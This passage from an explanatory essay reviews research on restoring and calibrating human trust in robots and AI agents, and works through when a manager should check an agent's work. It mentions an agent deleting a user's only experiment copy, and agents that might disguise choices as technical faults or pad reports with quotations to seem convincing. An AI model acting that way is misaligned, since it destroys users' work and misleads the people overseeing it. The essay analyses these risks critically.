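Students' ratings of benevolence and integrity returned almost to their starting levels when the robot or human blamed the sensor. Admitting to a choice lowered the benevolence ratings further, although the explosion was the same. Ability ratings recovered only partly in either case. Students rated the robot and the human similarly, perhaps because both were characters on a screen.

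Every student heard an explanation, so the experiment can't show how much trust would have returned without one. The comparison between the two explanations is more reliable, but they differed in more than the cause they gave. The partner that blamed its sensor also said "I failed to advise you correctly", which may have worked as an apology.

Software agents make choices like this too. The agent that deleted someone's only copy of an experiment did so to free up disk space. If users respond as these students did, an agent that truthfully says "I skipped the check to save time" will lose more trust than one that blames a technical fault. Training agents to maximise users' trust could therefore reward explanations that disguise decisions as faults.

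### Correcting the mistake

A robot can regain trust without saying anything. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the bet. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after the first video.

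| What the robot did first | It then stopped | It then completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 | +1.93 |

The score rose by 1.31 when the robot succeeded immediately, and the researchers found no clear difference when it failed first and then succeeded. Participants who had seen only a failure regained their confidence after watching the robot succeed in two more videos. Each average comes from about 30 people, so the numbers are rough, and the evidence that some failures do more damage than others is weak.

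Such a quick recovery can be reasonable. Suppose someone expects the robot to succeed 70% of the time, based on a vague impression that counts about as much as having watched two attempts. By Bayes' rule, their estimate should fall to 47% after one failure, then return to 68% after two successes.

The thermos result is more worrying because 42% of participants thought the robot had succeeded when it had smoothly completed the wrong task. An office agent that neatly updates the wrong month's figures could keep its user's trust in the same way.

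In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve puzzles with a physical robot that failed in three of the six rounds. It froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to pick one up. After some failures it carried on as if nothing had happened. After others it apologised, said something might have gone wrong and asked the participant to make any fixes needed. After the rest it named the fault, apologised and fixed the puzzle if a piece was missing or misplaced.

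When the robot had misplaced or missed a piece, participants trusted it more if it admitted a possible fault or fixed the fault than if it stayed silent. The difference in trust between admitting and fixing was too small to measure. But the robot admitted a possible fault only when there was one, and participants could see the problem on the table. If an expenses agent ended every run with "something might have gone wrong", the manager would learn nothing from the warning and would have to search all 14 receipts for a mistake.

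Tabatabaei and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lane and colleagues in which robots that corrected their mistakes without asking regained more trust than those that waited for approval. This result may not hold for software agents, whose users sometimes object to competent work because they did not authorise it.

### Promises and repeated failures

A promise to improve can restore trust, but breaking it lowers trust further. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one study in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another study they cite, a robot promised to improve and then failed again, and trust fell further than when the robot had not responded to its first failure.

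*WSM-Aware HRI* reports that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as failures accumulate. *When Robots Say No* describes work by Esterwood and Robert in which no strategy restored trust to its original level after repeated failures, although the next failure may have come too soon for trust to recover.

A software agent's promise is especially doubtful because the agent may have no record of it in the next session. If an agent says "I won't email finance again without asking", its manager would do better to remove its permission to send email than to rely on the promise.

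Most of these results come from robots or advisers, and none from an agent that had damaged the participant's own work. The chatbot studies are closer to that situation, but a chatbot's user usually has no damaged work to restore. An apology's effect may also depend on how human the system seems. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, apologies and denials worked better on people who attributed more conscious experience to the robot.

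### When restored trust is over-trust

*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 30 people in which a four-legged robot failed to deliver building materials, then showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 out of 100 after the failure and rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In a second task, which involved gathering information, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

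The robot had done nothing in the meantime to show that it was more reliable, so participants had no new evidence to justify any recovery the apology caused. Their ratings of its warmth recovered more than their ratings of its competence, so they partly separated the two. The experiment had no comparison group without an apology, so it cannot show how much of the recovery the apology caused.

OwnYourAI describes two kinds of blame, but an AI system that learned from too few similar images and one that "does not yet support" certain features may have the same defect. If one description restores more reliance than the other, the difference comes from the wording, and the next estimate is just as likely to be wrong. The summary suggests that even a deceitful apology might be acceptable in some settings, such as a navigation aid that needs to keep its user calm. That reasoning does not suit delegated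 work, because the user needs to know the real cause to decide what to check next time.

*Beyond bullshit* argues that chatbots can't truly apologise, because they are not the kind of moral agents whose apologies could matter. Even if that is right, an agent's message after a failure can be useful. The manager can learn which receipts to check from "The scan was too faint to read", but not from "I'm very sorry". Zhu and colleagues recommend combining an explanation with an acknowledgement of the mistake, and they want designers to calibrate trust rather than maximise it. An apology that restores trust also improves its calibration only when the user has lost more trust than the failure justified.

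### Uncertainty cues and plans

Designers can also try to align trust with reliability before anything goes wrong, for example by having the agent say "I'm not sure" when an answer is doubtful. *Keeping Agents Honest* (Asisof, Sou and Nißen, 2026) tested such cues in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and argues that the cues motivate users to check answers. Users who checked by reading the agent's explanation found the process smoother than those who went to the information sources, but reported lower trust and reliance.

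Users are justified in trusting an answer more after reading its sources only if the sources support it. A warning cue keeps trust in line with reliability only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, and agents are still poor at telling the two apart.

Another approach is to show users the plan before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they took part in carrying it out.

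Participating in the agent's planning and execution helped people fix errors in both, which could improve results. But it did not bring their trust in the outcome into line with its correctness. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong. Participating also required a lot of mental effort and made people less confident in their decisions, and some people's edits made the plan worse.

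A plan can't reveal mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. "Read the receipts, fill in the form, send the claim" is a sensible plan even if the agent goes on to misread a receipt. To catch that mistake, the manager needs evidence of what the agent did, such as each amount next to an image of its receipt.

### Expert humans and AI agents in a quiz

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied delegation and advice in a quiz tournament that paired 23 experienced players with 16 AI agents built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each team chose two agents for each round, at first knowing only their nicknames.

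In one part of the game, an agent could answer as soon as it was ready, and a wrong answer shut out its whole team. The humans could mute an agent for the rest of the game but could not see its answer before it gave it. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence when the answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it.

Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting, but they muted later than the best moment in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. Early mutes came about ten questions too soon on average. Excessive distrust was therefore less common than excessive trust, but it could last for half a game.

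In the other part, the humans agreed on an answer, saw the two agents' answers with explanations and confidence ratings, and then gave a final answer.

| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans alone | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent on each question, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Humans after seeing both agents' answers | 81.7% |

In the published version, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer (under-reliance) and that wrong AI answers misled them 1.5% of the time (over-reliance). When one agent had the right answer but the other agreed with the humans' wrong one, under-reliance rose to 60.7%.

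When humans and agents disagreed, the agents' stated confidence was close to chance as a guide to who was right. Players relied on it in only 2.2% of their revisions, and 52.3% of those revised answers were right. An agent with a stated confidence of 93% was not necessarily more accurate than one with 87%, because each agent produced the number in its own way.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped more, making people 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or resembled the question's wording, although sound reasoning was a better sign of a correct answer. An agent could therefore make its report more convincing by filling it with quotations, so users need to be able to check the evidence.

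The players learned to choose better between the two agents. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early in the tournament and 75% by the end. The game quickly showed them which answers were wrong, an advantage most users of agents lack. The questions also targeted known weaknesses of people and AI, so the error rates may not apply to ordinary work.

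### When is it worth checking?

A user can't check everything, and calibrated trust is useful mainly because it shows where to check. The rule is the same as for an agent deciding whether to ask a question. If q is the chance of an error, c the chance of catching it and H the harm that catching it would prevent, checking is worthwhile when:

cost of checking < q × c × H

Suppose the expenses agent gets 5% of claims wrong, a check catches 70% of the bad ones, and each bad claim that gets through takes up five hours of the manager's time. Checking a claim then saves time on average if the check takes less than 10.5 minutes (0.05 × 0.7 × 300 minutes).

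Too much trust distorts this calculation by giving the manager a wrong value for q. If a well-worded apology leaves the manager believing that only 2% of claims are wrong, a check will seem worth at most 4.2 minutes. The manager will then skip a six-minute check that would have saved a net 4.5 minutes per claim on average. A manager who trusts too little and believes that 10% are wrong will waste time, spending up to 21 minutes on a check worth 10.5.

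A check can pass this test and still be too thorough. If a three-minute check catches 50% of errors and a ten-minute check catches 70%, the extra seven minutes of checking save only three minutes.

### Checking for silent errors

Silent errors are harder to catch, which lowers c, but they can do more harm because nobody corrects them. Suppose that 5% of claims are missing an amount, so the finance office would send them back the next day, and another 5% have a wrong but plausible amount that only an audit would reveal.

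| Error | Check | Chance of catching it | Harm prevented | Worth up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing amount | Quick look | 90% | 1 hour | 2.7 minutes |
| Wrong but plausible amount | Quick look | 10% | 20 hours | 6 minutes |
| Wrong but plausible amount | Compare with the receipts | 80% | 20 hours | 48 minutes |

A manager who glances at each claim will find few of the wrong amounts and most of the missing ones, which finance would have noticed anyway. Comparing the amounts with the receipts takes longer but is worth far more. If the only available check almost never catches a silent error, it may not be worth doing even when the potential harm is large. In that case the manager should look for a better check, restrict what the agent can do, or complete the task by hand.

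### When reliability differs by task

An average error rate can also send the manager to the wrong claims. Suppose that 80 of 100 claims are routine, with a 1% chance of error, and 20 involve foreign currencies, with a 21% chance. The average is still 5%. With the original figures of 70% caught and five hours of harm, a check is worth 2.1 minutes on a routine claim and 44 minutes on a foreign one. If every check takes ten minutes, the results are:

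| Claims checked | Time spent | Expected time saved | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 1,000 minutes | 1,050 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Only the 20 foreign ones | 200 minutes | 882 minutes | 682 minutes |

Checking every claim would save time on average, since a check takes ten minutes and saves 10.5, but nearly all the benefit comes from a fifth of the claims. A good warning system also helps identify the claims worth checking. With the detector from the earlier example, about 30% of flagged claims and 1.2% of unflagged ones were bad, so a check would save an average of about an hour on a flagged claim and two and a half minutes on an unflagged one.

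The manager still has to estimate q. If checks catch 40% of errors and the manager has found two in 100 claims, the true number is probably nearer five. The manager can get a better estimate by choosing a few claims at random and checking them thoroughly, including any that don't seem worth checking.

A manager needs to check about 59 claims thoroughly without finding an error to be 95% confident that an agent's error rate is below 5%. An agent that gets 5% of claims wrong has only a 4.8% chance of getting 59 in a row right (0.95^59). An update to the model or the harness can change the error rate, so earlier checks are weaker evidence afterwards.
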